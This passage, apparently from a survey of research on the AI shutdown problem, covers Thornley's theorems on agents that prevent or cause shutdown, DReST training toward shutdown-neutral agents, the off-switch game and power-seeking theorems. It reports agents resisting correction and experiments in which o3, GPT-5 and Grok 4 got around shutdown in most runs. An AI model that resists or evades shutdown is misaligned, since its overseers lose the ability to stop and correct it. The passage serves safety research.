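In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) shows that the difficulty isn't limited to agents that maximise expected utility. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent prefers the outcome without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one. Most of the theorem's assumptions are ordinary, such as that the agent has consistent preferences and thinks at least one step ahead. The assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such is more debatable.

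The second theorem shows that an agent can rarely avoid such a preference if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. It can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 short-long pairs. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long life to 3 in a short one. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

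Having to make sacrifices may not restrain it either, because a useful agent has to be patient. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent to an extra day of life in which it discovers nothing. By Thornley's third theorem, it would then give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering 101 tomorrow. More patient agents would give up more. In a later paper he concludes that, according to such theorems, "what we want is a knife edge", and that designers will rarely get it.

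An aversion to tampering would let the two outcomes differ by more before the agent tampered. In the button example, an aversion worth 5 would keep the agent from tampering until the outcomes differed by 12.5. But Thornley doubts that designers could rely on such an aversion. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering that came up in training, and an exceptional opportunity might outweigh the aversion.

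In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the first theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request can likewise change what an agent prefers. The request is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, and it makes resistance disobedient, which an agent that cares about people's wishes would want to avoid. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but he thinks it is a much bigger step to suppose that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

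If he is right, obeying a request is strictly better than resisting it, so designers don't need an exact tie. But this requires an agent that cares at least somewhat about what people want, and Thornley is looking for a safeguard that works even if training fails to produce such an agent.

### Preferences that improvements don't upset

Thornley suggests giving up completeness. In later work he proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. He defines an agent as preferring A to B if it would always choose A, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. The fact-discovering agent would always take 5 facts over 4 in a long life, but would choose at random between any short life and any long one.

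The agent would still have no preference between the short life and the long one if the long life had 300 facts instead of 3. Indifference in the ordinary sense means two options have equal value, so any improvement to one creates a preference. This agent has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with either 4 or 5, but it prefers the long life with 5 to the one with 4. No single utility scale can represent these preferences, because the short life would need the same utility as two long lives whose utilities differ.

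An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be reassuring. Thornley argues that, outside simple test environments, an agent's actions only change the probabilities of lives of different lengths. A competent agent with no preference between those lives won't spend time or resources to make one more likely, just as a diner who doesn't mind which of two desserts arrives won't tip the waiter to influence the choice. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time or resources, so the agent won't resist. This holds however good the longer life would be, whereas an agent with ordinary preferences is deterred only if the time and resources needed outweigh what it gains from a longer life.

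Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested a training method for this, called DReST, on simple agents in a gridworld, a small map of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. In their gridworlds, an agent collects coins until it shuts down, and it can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. It plays 32 runs in gridworlds that look identical, with no memory of earlier runs. In run i, a coin of value c earns

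λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where k is the number of available life lengths, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. They set λ to 0.9.

Dividing by m makes the lengths tie, since the best short life and the best long life both earn 1 before the other factor applies. That factor reduces the reward for repeating a length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two runs. In the third run, the factor is 0.9 for a long life and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent with no memory can't deliberately alternate, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time.

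In the earlier example of a coding agent, a mixture of two policies was optimal only at an exact tie. Under DReST, an even mixture is strictly better than any other split, and small reward errors change the optimal split only slightly. With just two runs, overrating long lives by 1% moves their optimal probability from 50% to about 55%. The agent keeps choosing both lengths until the error reaches about 11%.

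### Tests and objections

Cullen and colleagues tested their agents in gridworlds that weren't part of training. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (an even split). Agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75, which corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available in a life of the length they had chosen, compared with 64 to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting.

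A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained two open language models on written choices between short and long lives. On new tasks, the probability of choosing a long life fell from 99.5% to 49% in Qwen3-8B and from 79% to 50% in Llama-3.1-8B.

In a harder test, the models could accept lower scores to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, a model is drafting a speech that will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and the chance of an early shutdown is 60%. The model can reduce this chance to 30%, but the time this takes lowers the scores to 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but an agent that takes the probabilities of early and late shutdown as given would decline, because the score is lower in both cases.

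Training reduced the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 62% to 30% in Qwen and from 42% to 23% in Llama. Thornley's theory predicts zero, so the models had only partly learned the intended behaviour. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score for both lengths, which suggests it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown altogether.

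One objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose an agent to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. The agent might swap a long life with 5 facts for a short life with 3, and then swap that for a long life with 4. To avoid such losses, it might fill in its missing preferences and stop being neutral. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing trades that would leave it with a worse life than one of the same length it had already given up. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect present choices, but a designer only needs agents to be able to do it.

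Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful, since a longer life often lets an agent do more good. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would collect 100, while a neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues would still give the neutral agent a perfect score for usefulness, because they compare its coins with the most it could collect in the length it chose. They acknowledge that this isn't usefulness in the everyday sense. They expect neutral agents to be useful in that sense too, at least when the agents treat the probability of shutdown as fixed, but haven't yet tested this.

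### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot is unsure how good the plan is for the person. Suppose it thinks the plan is worth −10 with probability p and 10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. Going ahead is then worth 10(1 − 2p) on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 10(1 − p), which is 10p more. When p is 10%, waiting is worth 9 and going ahead is worth 8. Because of this gap, the robot would still wait if these values changed slightly.

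The advantage of waiting over going ahead shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and the two options tie when p is zero. If the person also makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is better by 10(p − e). The robot therefore goes ahead without asking whenever it thinks the person is more likely to be wrong than its plan is.

Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this deference depends on the robot having a good model of what people might want. In his examples, programmers' mistakes in specifying the possible reward functions remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. If the true reward isn't among the possibilities, the robot may become confident in a wrong one and treat a command to stop as uninformative.

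In the numerical example, suppose the plan is harmful 10% of the time and the person errs 2% of the time. Waiting should be better by 0.8. If the robot's model puts the chance of harm at only 1%, the robot calculates that going ahead is better by 0.1. The size of the error needed to reverse the robot's choice depends on the gap between the chance of harm and the person's error rate. If the person errs 9% of the time instead, underestimating the 10% chance of harm by 2 percentage points is enough.

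Soares and colleagues give an example of uncertainty that doesn't make an agent accept correction. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would want to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal itself.

Private information can complicate deference even when both sides act optimally. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either the person or the AI system more information can make the system defer more or less often. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds shutdown instructions to a related game and requires that, after such an instruction, blocking the shutdown always be a dominated choice. A tie between blocking and complying wouldn't meet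 this standard.

### Counting the rewards that favour shutdown

The shutdown problem starts from the idea that most goals give an agent a reason to keep running. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves a version of this. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can end up either in shutdown or in one of n other states where it can stay forever. It will choose whichever has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1). This is 10% with nine other states and 0.1% with 999. An exact tie has probability zero, so in this model designers would almost never get an indifferent agent by chance.

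The theorems don't require random rewards, because "most" refers to a count of permutations, which are all the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. For example, if shutdown and two other states have rewards of 5, 2 and 1, there are six permutations, and shutdown gets the 5 in only two of them. For any reward function, at least as many permutations favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown. Permutations in which shutdown ties with ending up somewhere else count for neither side.

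In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single game-over state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions in this sense, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

But designers don't pick an arrangement at random, so counting arrangements doesn't give a probability. If designers made shutdown the best state in half of the rewards they wrote, the probability that it was best would be one half, no matter how many other states there were. Counting arguments about deception have the same problem. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but adds that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

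*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the argument to goals that an agent might have learned in training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move on to states it never visited in training. If a goal favours shutdown, we can swap its rewards for the shutdown state and another state that the agent can keep returning to. The new goal favours avoiding shutdown if the agent discounts the future only slightly. Training placed no constraint on either reward, so both goals fit the training data equally well. With n such states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the data favour avoiding shutdown.

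Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of these goals. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. Brown and Young's maze agents partly support his view, because the preferences that training left open followed clear patterns, though not always ones a designer would have wanted.

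Experiments with language models suggest that shutdown behaviour depends heavily on instructions. Thorstad discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from models following the original instruction to finish the task. The size of these drops isn't evidence of a near-tie, because an explicit instruction is a large change.

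Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking, later called the result "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems concern policies that are optimal for a given reward function. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training but doesn't necessarily become its goal. If so, counting the reward functions that favour shutdown doesn't show how often trained agents will resist being shut down.
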